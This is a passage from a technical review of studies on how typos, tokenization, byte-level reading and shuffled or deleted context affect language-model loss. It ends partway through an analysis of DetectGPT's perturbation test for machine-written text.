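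A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge in part, is that alphabetical sorting turns a given word into the same string every time. The tokenizer can learn the new spelling, and the model can treat it as another word, so the sorted text is closer to a cipher than to text with typos. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do without most of the letter order inside words if it trains on the altered spelling from the start. It gives little evidence about how a model that learned normal spelling handles "doctro".

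### The same letters in different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of tokenization alone. A tokenizer's vocabulary normally allows many ways to cut a text. The word "cat" could also enter the model as "c" and "at", or as three letters, and all three versions spell the same word. The researchers gave models the same text in a random finer cut or in single characters, and compared their scores on 20 benchmarks:

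| Model | Score kept, random cut | Score kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of these models had trained on such cuts. Qwen's small loss shows that a model can encode which letters its tokens contain and reassemble a word from pieces it never saw in that combination. OLMo's much larger loss shows that unfamiliar tokens can seriously harm performance even when every letter is in place. Scores generally fall as the number of pieces rises. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the same kinds of cut across languages and, as its title indicates, the loss varies between them.

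Splitting text into smaller tokens can even help when a task depends on individual characters. Llama counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when it read single characters, compared with 66.5% with the usual tokens. Its accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

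All these models had gone through instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 had not, and when given a question split into single characters, they produced misspelled text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". At most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English words. The example was still on topic, since the user wanted to host guests.

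Zheng and colleagues explain this by proposing that base and tuned models both treat the odd tokens as misspellings but respond to them differently. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own, whereas a tuned model answers a question and doesn't have to copy its spelling.

Base models may predict more errors after a string of errors, which is sensible because sloppy text usually stays sloppy. But if an experimenter follows a misspelled passage with a clean one, that prediction would be wrong and the loss on the clean words would rise. This increase needn't mean that the model failed to understand the misspelled passage.

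### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models avoid retokenization because a wrong letter changes one byte without altering the bytes around it. The usual test is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, so random guessing scores about 25%.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports an average advantage of 8 points on misspelled and otherwise garbled HellaSwag questions over a token-based model trained on the same data. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), a token-based model scored 54.5% on the clean questions and an average of 30.9% across five kinds of damage, keeping only a fifth of its margin over guessing. Every byte-level model in the comparison kept more of its margin, although none was deliberately trained on damaged text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found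 a similar gap on text in capitals, where its byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% and a token-based Llama 3.2 scored 29.6%.

An older comparison gave more mixed results, with character reading evidently helping much more on some tasks than on others. The models Moradi and Samwald tested in 2021 included ELMo, which builds its words from characters, and RoBERTa, which uses subword tokens. In classifying questions, one inserted letter lowered ELMo's score by 4.4 points and RoBERTa's by 13.9. The drops were closer in recognising names (7.2 and 9.0) and in judging the similarity of sentences (9.6 and 10.4).

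Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *MambaByte*, measured the loss itself. They used the same amount of computation to train two models of about a billion parameters on books, one with subword tokens and one with bytes. They then divided the test books into chunks of 100 words, damaged every other chunk, and measured perplexity per word only on the undamaged chunks, so the result excludes the loss on the damaged words.

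They report increases in perplexity. The two models started at about the same level on the undamaged test books, 33.9 for subwords and 33.0 for bytes, and with these figures as the baseline the increases convert to loss per word:

| Damage to the other chunks | Rise in loss, subwords | Rise in loss, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped, 5% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped, 30% | 2.98 | 0.63 |
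| Letters dropped, 5% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Letters dropped, 30% | 1.99 | 0.67 |
| Letters repeated, 5% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Letters repeated, 30% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Letters capitalised, 30% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 7.45 | 0.62 |

When 5% of letters are swapped, the byte model's loss rises 40% as much as the subword model's. If the byte model's increase reflects the damage to the spelling, more than half of the subword model's increase comes from broken tokens. This division is rough because the two models may also differ in how they use distant text.

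Broken-up tokens alone don't explain two of the rows. Repeated letters also break up tokens, but the subword model does no worse on them than the byte model. Spaced capitals keep every letter in order, and the byte model handles them, so missing information can't explain the subword model's huge rise in loss. If the model ignored the damaged chunks, its loss would rise by much less than 7.45 per word, because it could still use the clean words around each prediction. The spaced text must therefore be misleading it. Perhaps the model predicts that the strange format will continue, like the base models that answered in misspellings.

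Wang and colleagues conclude that a tokenized vocabulary "fundamentally limits" subword models. This claim goes beyond their data, at least for later models. Qwen2.5's results with single characters suggest that a subword model can learn to cope with unfamiliar pieces.

### Neighbouring letters and edit distance

If broken tokens explain only part of the harm, some property of the damaged spelling should explain the rest. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, proposed that what counts is how many characters keep their neighbours. They rearranged the words, subwords or characters of the GLUE tests in about 50 ways and described each result with three measures:

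- the share of neighbouring character pairs that survive, on a scale from 0 to 1
- the average distance that characters have moved, as a share of the text's length
- the number of characters per token, which falls as words break into fragments

Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." moves the characters by an average of 29% of the text's length but leaves the pair score at 0.92. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." moves them by only 4% but lowers the pair score to 0.32. Most readers would find the second version much harder to read. Across all the edits, the models' accuracy was closely related to the pair score and only weakly related to the distance moved.

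The researchers also call their measure a much more robust explanation of the damage than Levenshtein distance. This may be because Levenshtein distance can rate moving a phrase as a greater change than misspelling several words, even though the move leaves every word readable. Moving a ten-letter phrase within a sentence can take up to 20 insertions and deletions, but it separates at most three pairs of neighbouring characters. Changing one inner letter in each of ten words takes only ten substitutions but breaks 20 pairs.

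Edits that break pairs of neighbouring letters usually break tokens too, so tokenization could explain the result. Clouâtre and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that read single characters, and the correlation with the pair score stayed about the same. They conclude that broken tokens are not the main cause of the damage. But the correlation only shows that the same edits are the worst for both types of model. It doesn't show that they do equal damage to both, and in the experiments by Tao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues they didn't. The loss of neighbouring letters may determine which edits hurt most, while the tokenizer makes many of them hurt more.

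The 2021 study tested no large text-generating models, and all its scores are for understanding tasks, so the pair score may not predict a rise in loss as well as it predicts performance on those tasks.

### Realistic typos in twelve languages

Random letter changes are a poor imitation of human typing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that makes more plausible mistakes in twelve languages, based on their keyboard layouts. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, favours letters in the middle or at the end, and then does one of four things:

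- replaces the letter with a neighbouring key
- inserts an extra letter
- leaves the letter out
- swaps two neighbouring letters, provided that different hands type them

The program skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, so that a typo cannot change the answer to a calculation. Human judges rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 English sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 when the program did not use its keyboard rules. The rules improved the results in every language tested except Arabic.

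The researchers tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. A 10% rate here means one typo per ten words, which is much milder than changing 10% of characters.

Typos had little effect on how accurately the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's accuracy barely changed at the 10% rate, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues infer that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

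The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a model can guess one of three answers in the inference test and can hardly guess a number. The detailed results for one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over four languages, make the difference visible:

| Typo rate | Inference between sentences | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 43.2% | 38.8% |

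Between the lowest and the highest rate, the model's score falls by 12.6 points on inference and 15 points on arithmetic. Guessing gives 33.3% on inference, so the model's margin over guessing falls from 22.5 points to 9.9, a loss of more than half. On arithmetic, it loses only 28% of its score. By this measure, inference is more fragile than arithmetic, at least for this model.

At the highest typo rate, the same model scored 38.8% on arithmetic with realistic typos and 12.0% with typos that weren't based on the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models' training text contains realistic typos. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the rate, and GPT-2's losses on random characters probably overstate the effect of ordinary typos.

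Typos affected larger models somewhat less. At the 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed the same trend, but Qwen's smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make models more resistant to typos. Scores generally fell less in English, French and German than in Bengali, Hindi and Arabic.

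### Training on misspelled text

Training on misspelled text should lower a model's loss on such text, but there is a limit to how far. Let *X* be a clean text and *Y* its misspelled version, and let *H* stand for entropy, which is the lowest expected loss that any model could reach. Then

$$H(Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The middle term is the unpredictability of the errors, and the last is the uncertainty about the original that remains after reading the misspelled version. If a model can always work out the original, the last term is zero, and the model's loss is the clean loss plus the full unpredictability of the errors.

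Suppose each letter has a 10% chance of turning into one of the other 25. The unpredictability per letter is then

$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 25 = 0.65$$

or 0.93 bits. If four fifths of the bytes in a text are letters, that is about 0.75 bits per byte. The token-based model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* had a loss of 0.756 bits per byte on clean educational web pages. A reader with the same clean loss and a perfect grasp of every misspelled word would still see its loss roughly double. So no amount of training can bring the loss on randomly misspelled text down to the clean level.

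The cost on clean text can in principle be tiny. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) describes a training set with some garbled passages as a mixture. If a share α of passages is garbled, the probability of any passage *x* under the mixture is

$$P(x) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{clean}}(x) + \alpha\,P_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

If a fraction α of the training text is random noise, the probability of a clean passage under the mixture is at least (1 − α) times its probability under the clean text alone. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would add at most −ln(1 − α) to the loss of a whole clean passage. At α = 20%, the highest level in that study, this is 0.22, or 0.0002 per token in a passage of 1,000 tokens. The increase is small because the first few words are enough to distinguish clean text from noise. Real models have limited capacity and training time,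 so the study trained GPT-2 models on data with 1%, 5% and 20% random noise and measured their loss on clean web text.

The argument doesn't apply when errors are scattered through every passage, because the model then never sees clean text to learn from. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) covers both this kind of damage and samples that are corrupted entirely. Its models had 160 million parameters and were trained on web text with shuffled tokens or corrupted spans. A short earlier phase of training on structured artificial sequences lowered the final validation loss, and the reduction grew as the corruption increased. Random sequences had almost no such effect. The corruption changed tokens rather than spelling, so the result is only indirect evidence about typos.

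The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, may matter too. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 and 354 million parameters on clean web text with either Adam or the newer Muon. The models trained with Muon predicted corrupted text better. Because Muon learns faster and both optimizers had the same training budget, some of this advantage may come from a lower loss on all text.

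Few studies have directly measured the loss on misspelled text before and after training on such text, so most of the evidence comes from other measures. Tao and colleagues found that training on noisy text reduced the shift in next-token probabilities and also improved news classification. On articles with 30% noise, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rose by 13 percentage points after this training, while its accuracy on clean articles went from 67% to 68%.

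Tokenizers seem to limit how much a model can learn this way. *MANTa* (2022) compares T5, which uses subword tokens, with two byte-based models. The researchers deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. When the noise appeared only in the test, the models did about equally well. After fine-tuning on the same kind of noise, the byte-based models still performed well at every noise level, while T5 quickly got worse. *ByT5* (2021) reports that its byte-based model also did better than its subword counterpart under every kind of noise that both had trained on. A likely reason is that random errors break the same word into different tokens each time, so a subword model has to learn each broken form almost separately.

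Robustness to one kind of error carries over poorly to others. Tao and colleagues trained a sentence model on pairs of clean and misspelled sentences. The model then kept 59% of its score when 10% of characters were wrong, up from 52%, but it did slightly worse on clean text and no better on text with missing words. Training on a mixture of character errors, keyboard typos and word errors helped just as much with misspellings and preserved the model's robustness to word errors.

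## Edits to earlier text, with loss measured on what follows

In some experiments, researchers edit only the earlier part of a text and measure the loss only on the later words, as Wang and colleagues did with misspellings. This keeps the improbability of the edited words from adding to the measured loss. Researchers can also vary the distance between the edit and the predicted words to see how far back word order or word choice still affects the model's predictions.

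### Word order and word identity in an LSTM

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, 2018) applied this design to an LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained it on unedited text, either Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank or WikiText-2, and edited the context only at test time.

Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens on the news articles, or the last 250 on Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1% compared with using all the preceding text. The effect varied by word. Losing text more than 50 tokens back did not hurt predictions of frequent words, while rarer words needed more than 200 tokens. For determiners such as "the", the last 10 were enough.

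Word order mattered over a much shorter distance. Shuffling a 20-token stretch made predictions much worse if it was the most recent one, but had far less effect if it lay further back. Shuffling or even reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss. To test whether the LSTM used distant text at all, the researchers replaced the distant words with a random stretch of training text of the same length, and the loss rose. The model was therefore using the distant words but not their order, which Khandelwal and colleagues describe as having a rough sense of the topic.

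Deleting words gave similar results. Removing all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back raised perplexity on the news articles by about 65%, or 0.50 in loss, whereas removing the same number of random words raised it by 17%, or 0.16. Removing all function words, such as "of" and "the", raised it about as much as random deletion did. More than 20 tokens back, only the content words made much difference.

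Another test compared deleting a word with replacing it. When the word to predict had already occurred in the last 50 tokens, deleting that occurrence raised perplexity by almost 9%, and replacing it with another word raised perplexity by up to 14%. Both edits remove the same information, so the additional harm must come from the inserted word. When the word to predict had occurred only further back, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by just 2%, compared with 12% for deleting all the distant text, so the LSTM was apparently inferring such words from the topic rather than copying them.

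### The same test on a transformer

The LSTM has to compress everything it has read into its running summary, which may have lost distant word order. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, can look up earlier tokens directly. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) took transformers trained on Wikipedia articles or on books, shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage and measured the loss on the other 256. The pattern was much the same as for the LSTM, with minimal change in the loss on tokens more than about 50 positions past the shuffled stretch.

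A minimal change in loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much the distant text lowered the loss before the edit. In another of their experiments, a model for books reached a perplexity of 16.95 when each of its 12 layers could attend to the previous 512 tokens and 20.19 when each could attend to only the previous 8, a difference in loss of 0.17. Since layers can pass information to one another, the restricted model could still use text up to 12 × 8 = 96 tokens back, so text beyond that lowered the loss by at most about 0.17 per token. An edit could remove most of this benefit and still barely change a graph of the total loss.

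### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, therefore measured the harm done by an edit as a share of the benefit that the context had provided. They built on the concept of usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues had defined a year earlier. For a context *X*, a next token *Y* and a class of models 𝒱, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_1(Y)\right] - \min_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_2(Y \mid X)\right]$$

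In practice, one trains a model that never receives *X*, trains another that does, and subtracts the second loss from the first. The restriction to a class of models matters because no realistic model can use some kinds of information. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text that contains a user's hashed password (a code computed from the password) and later the password itself. In principle the code narrows the password to a few candidates, but no known program can find them efficiently, so the code's usable information is zero.

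To measure an edit, they compare three losses on the same later tokens. *L*<sub>full</sub> is the loss with the intact earlier text, *L*<sub>none</sub> the loss without it and *L*<sub>edited</sub> the loss with the edited version. The share of usable information that the edit removes, which they call the ablated information, is

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

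Each loss comes from a model trained on that kind of context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.60 without the earlier text, 3.50 with it and 3.54 with a shuffled version. The intact text lowers the loss by 0.10 and shuffling raises it by 0.04, so shuffling removes 40% of the usable information. This fraction is 0 if the edited text is as useful as the original and 1 if it is no more useful than having no earlier text.

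O'Connor and Andreas trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia. In each example, they edited the first 512 tokens and left the next 512 untouched. They report separate results for the first 256 untouched tokens (mid-range) and the last 256 (long-range). In the long-range results, at least 256 tokens of clean text separate the edited text from the word to predict. All the edits moved or deleted whole words, so they didn't change any spellings. The predicted text was always in normal order, unlike in experiments that train a model only on reordered sentences.

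### What the edits removed

| Edit to the earlier text | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens that came before it in the article | 55% | 69% |
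| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Shuffling all the words removed 84% of the long-range information. This is compatible with the finding that order stops mattering after 50 tokens, because the long-range information was small to begin with. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or 0.04 in loss. If the distant text lowered loss by roughly that much in the long-range condition, shuffling all the words raised loss by about 0.034 per token, and shuffling the sentences raised it by about 0.006. Either increase would be too small to see in the graphs of the earlier studies.

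At long range, the order of words within sentences matters more than the order of the sentences. Shuffling the sentences scrambles the sequence of events or arguments but keeps each word among its neighbours, and most of the benefit of the earlier text survived. A complete shuffle separates those neighbours. Shuffling words only within their own sentences removed 55% of the long-range benefit, so keeping words in the same sentence preserves a good deal of it, and their order inside the sentence accounts for much of the rest.

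The share lost to a complete shuffle probably doubles at long range because the 256 clean tokens in between already give the model much of the article's vocabulary, so further shuffled words from the same article add little. The results for substituting older text fit this explanation, since that text is usually on the same topic and also replaced less of the original's value at long range.

Shuffling words within groups of three turns "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will" into "Vinken, Pierre 61 will old, years". O'Connor and Andreas point out that it can also turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Yet it removed only 14% of the mid-range information, and they conclude that predictions depend on which words occur near one another and hardly on fine-grained order. The same shuffling removed 41% of the long-range information, which fits this conclusion less well.

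Even the 14% does not show that who bit whom makes no difference to the model's predictions. Three words have only six orders, and grammar usually rules out most of them. A model trained on text shuffled this way can learn to restore the original order, much as Sperduti and Moreo's model learned to read words with sorted letters. Reorderings that produce a good sentence with a different meaning, like the one with the dog, are presumably rare. Few of the words in the following 256 tokens depend on who did the biting, so a model that got every such case wrong could still have a low average loss.

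### When deleting words improves prediction

The models needed surprisingly few of the earlier words. In the mid-range condition, deleting everything except nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping the verbs too reduced this to 13%. Keeping only function words removed far more. Names alone were a poor substitute for nouns in general, so the benefit of earlier text doesn't come only from people and places that the article mentions again. (The paper's abstract gives a stronger summary, that keeping only nouns and shuffling words within sentences each remove less than 15% at both ranges. The detailed results, with 20% for nouns and 55% for the long-range sentence shuffle, do not support it.)

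In the long-range condition, models given only content words predicted the later text better than models given the full text. The formula therefore gives a negative value for the information this edit removed. This is impossible in theory, since a model given the full text could always learn to ignore the function words.

O'Connor and Andreas attribute the result to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that do not recur elsewhere. Their model's perplexity was roughly 11% higher on new text than on its training text. Removing function words leaves fewer accidental details to learn while keeping most of the content. As a check, they filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back in the article. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range. They take this as consistent with overfitting, because adding text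 gives the model more to overfit.

Changes this small are weak support, but the explanation is plausible for another reason. An 11% gap in perplexity is a difference of about 0.10 in loss, more than twice the 0.04 reduction that the distant text provided. A modest reduction in overfitting could therefore outweigh whatever the function words contributed. The other long-range percentages are also less certain than they look, because an edit that discards useful information but also reduces overfitting will seem less harmful than it is. Training on a much larger collection of text, where overfitting is slight, would test this explanation.

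### Missing information and unfamiliar input

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated several of the edits using the LSTM study's method, with a model trained only on normal text. The training did include padding in place of missing context, so that blank space would not be unfamiliar in the test. The two designs gave fairly similar results for shuffling within groups of three and for shuffling such groups within a sentence, but very different results for deletion. Reducing the earlier text to certain kinds of word raised the loss only a little when the model had trained on such text, but a great deal when it had not.

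The words that remained were the same in both designs, and so was the information in them. The difference must come from how unfamiliar the input was. Writing *L*\*<sub>edited</sub> for the loss of the model that never trained on edited text, the rise splits into two parts:

$$L^{*}_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{\left(L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{full}}\right)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\left(L^{*}_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{edited}}\right)}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}$$

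In the invented example, the loss was 3.50 with intact text and 3.54 with shuffled text after suitable training. If a model without that training has a loss of 3.65 with shuffled text, the rise is 0.15, of which only 0.04 reflects missing information. That model would do better with no earlier text (3.60), although the shuffled text still contains 60% of the original's usable information.

When a model is tested on edits it wasn't trained on, a small rise in loss is much more informative than a large one. A large rise may come from lost meaning, unfamiliar input or both. Training on an edit should only lower the loss on it, so the rise without such training is an upper bound on the missing information, as Khandelwal and colleagues noted about their own measurements. The unfamiliarity of reordered text therefore doesn't undermine their finding that an LSTM makes no use of distant word order.

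Their result for content words is less certain. Deleting equally many random words controls for the amount of missing text, but text without any nouns or verbs is also stranger than text with random gaps, which may explain part of the 65% increase. The direction of the result is probably right, since function words alone were of little use even to models trained on such text.

Training a model on lists of nouns shows how much information the nouns contain, but not whether an ordinary model gets its information from them. An ordinary model might rely on sentence structure that a retrained model can do without. The claim that "the model ignores word order" therefore requires testing an ordinary model on edited text, while the claim that "word order carries little information" requires training a model on edited text.

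Later studies of deleted words mostly tested models without such training and scored their answers rather than measuring loss. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting function words and punctuation consistently lowered scores on academic questions and on a test of finding facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Scores dropped even when GPT-4o chose the deletions and was told to preserve the meaning. The paper concludes that these tokens are disproportionately important for preserving context, but unfamiliar input would have produced the same drop.

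*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" from a prompt had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" lowered performance. Deleting the same word had a larger effect in tasks with long contexts. A speculative explanation in the paper is that models use the positions of uninformative words to hold intermediate results. If so, a deletion could lower performance even if it removed no information and would not confuse a reader.

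In a smaller experiment, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that deleting function words lowered accuracy more than masking them. The paper infers that the positions of function words help models process a sentence. But deletion also puts words side by side that are rarely adjacent, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the loss of positions.

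### Distant text in larger models

O'Connor and Andreas trained small models on 103 million words, a tiny training set by later standards. Larger models draw on text much further back. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English*, the loss on many kinds of English text keeps falling as the context grows to at least about 10,000 characters. The paper also found that models learn long-range structure only gradually during training, so small models with little training may have missed much of it. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) cites studies in which perplexity still fell when the context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. These later measurements varied only the amount of distant text, not its order or wording.

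Language models can predict most words without distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They hid all but the last 32 tokens, then revealed more until the model gave the actual next token a clearly higher probability than any other. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. This helps explain why edits to distant text hardly change the average loss.

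The 75% to 80% figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, and these contribute little to the loss. Vakilian and colleagues found that reproducing the model's whole set of next-token probabilities often took much more context. Under their stricter criterion, many cases in the shorter documents required nearly all the text. The loss depends on those probabilities, so it should be somewhat more sensitive to distant text than the figure suggests.

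Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured the effect of order more directly. He ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 449 documents in seven languages, including novels, news and conversations, and repeated part of the work with Mistral-7B. The model predicted 30 tokens from the middle of each document, given between 0 and 1,024 tokens of preceding text, either intact or with all the tokens shuffled. For each increase in the length of the preceding text, he calculated how much perplexity fell per added token when the text was intact, and subtracted how much it fell per added token when the text was shuffled.

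This advantage of intact text remained positive even at the longest distances, close to 1,000 tokens. It fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, with an average exponent of 1.04. An exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the stretches from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 tokens back contribute equally in total, because the longer stretch has ten times as many tokens, each with a tenth of the effect. Barenholtz emphasizes this balance. In units of loss, however, the exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold stretch contributes only about two thirds as much as the one before (10<sup>−0.18</sup> = 0.66).

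The shuffled version controls for a flaw in cutting text off. On sequences of random tokens, perplexity also fell as the context grew, even though one token gave no information about the next. A model can presumably recognise from a few random tokens that more will follow and spread its probabilities accordingly. Subtracting the result for the shuffled version brought the effect on random sequences close to zero. *Learning from Context* (2026) uses shuffling rather than cutting for a similar reason, since cutting text off creates an artificial beginning and can disturb the model's handling of positions. Its test on GPT-2 Large shuffled the older words of a sentence and kept the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens in place. For real text, predictions were better with the original order in all three cases.

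Barenholtz's shuffle scrambles the nearest words along with the distant ones, and shuffled text of any length helped the model little. Subtracting that small benefit leaves most of the ordinary benefit of distant text, including the benefit of its content. The inverse-distance curve therefore doesn't mean that the *order* of words 1,000 tokens back matters much. The shuffle also moved tokens rather than whole words, which would break up multi-token words and make the input even stranger.

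He therefore ran a second test that shuffles only one band of text further back and leaves all the nearer text intact, which is essentially the LSTM experiment with a modern model. The order within the band measurably affected the loss at every distance, but the effect declined faster, to about a twentieth for each tenfold increase in distance, and faster still towards the far end. When he shuffled or reversed whole sentences, the increase in loss approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. Larger models thus seem to make some use of distant order, whereas the LSTM made none, but most of the long-range benefit still comes from the content of the sentences.

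Many earlier sentences each contribute a little to that benefit. Barenholtz deleted one earlier sentence at a time from 40 English documents, half of them fiction and half talks. Deleting a sentence within 32 tokens of the predicted text made the prediction worse about 90% of the time. Beyond 500 tokens, that figure fell to 55% to 60%, compared with about 50% if deletions had only random effects.

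Neither Barenholtz nor Vakilian and colleagues trained their models on edited contexts, so their results on larger models have the same ambiguity as the LSTM study. Changing the order of distant sentences has only a small effect, so that order can contribute only a little to prediction. The large difference between intact and fully shuffled text combines the effects of missing information and unfamiliar input. Separating them would require fine-tuning a model such as Llama on shuffled contexts and measuring how much of the difference remains.

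## Small rewrites of machine-written and memorized text

The rise in loss after an edit depends both on what the edit destroyed and on how well the model predicted the original wording. Two lines of research use this second factor. One tests whether a model wrote a text, and the other tests whether a text was in the model's training data. Both rewrite the text slightly in many ways and compare its loss with the average loss of the rewrites.

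### Comparing a text with its rewrites

For a text *x* and rewrites *x̃*<sub>1</sub> to *x̃<sub>n</sub>*, the gap in loss is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i) - L(x)$$

A second model makes the rewrites by filling in blanks. If a program hides "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat", this model may fill the blank with "lay" or "slept". The program repeats this with other words until it has perhaps 100 versions, and the model under study then computes the loss of each.

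The rewrites have nearly the same topic, style and length as the original, so subtracting their average removes most of the influence of these on the loss. An example with invented losses:

| Text | Loss | Loss of five rewrites | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report by the model | 2.10 | 2.31, 2.25, 2.38, 2.19, 2.42 | 2.31 | 0.21 |
| News report by a person | 3.05 | 3.12, 2.96, 3.20, 3.01, 3.06 | 3.07 | 0.02 |
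| Recipe by a person | 2.00 | 2.07, 1.98, 2.05, 2.02, 2.08 | 2.04 | 0.04 |

Only the first text is much more probable than its rewrites. The recipe's rewrites are almost as probable as the recipe itself, even though a test based on loss alone would rate the recipe the most likely to be machine-written, because its stock phrases are easy to predict.

### DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison as a test for machine-written text. The method hides two-word stretches that make up about 15% of a passage and uses T5, a model trained to fill in missing text, to replace them. It doesn't need to be trained on examples of human and machine text, but it needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to the passage.

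The usual score for such a test is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A detector flags every text whose gap exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. The ROC curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen human text. Suppose three machine texts have gaps of 0.21, 0.15 and 0.03, and three human texts have gaps of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02 (invented again). The machine text has the larger gap in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

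DetectGPT detected fake news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that also needed no training examples.

### Why a model's own text should have a larger gap

Mitchell and colleagues explain the result by the curvature of the model's log probability. Text sampled from the model tends to lie near a local maximum, where almost any small change lowers the log probability. Human text is more likely to lie where some small changes raise it and others lower it.

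If the landscape were smooth, the gap would measure its curvature directly. Let *f* be the log probability, and let each rewrite be a small random step *hu* from *x*, where the components of *u* are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Then, approximately,

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + hu)\right] \approx -\frac{h^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr} H$$

where tr *H* is the sum of the second derivatives of *f* along all the coordinate directions. The slope at *x* drops out because uphill and downhill steps cancel. At a peak the surface bends downwards in every direction, so the sum is negative and the gap is positive. Real texts don't form a smooth space, and a mask-filling program doesn't step evenly in all directions, so this is more an analogy than a proof.

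A short calculation supports the same conclusion without a smooth landscape. Suppose the rewriting program is as likely to turn *x* into *x̃* as to turn *x̃* into *x*, and let *q* be that probability. For texts sampled from the model's distribution *p*, the average difference in log probability is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,\tilde{x}} q(\tilde{x} \mid x)\,\left[p(x) - p(\tilde{x})\right]\left[\ln p(x) - \ln p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

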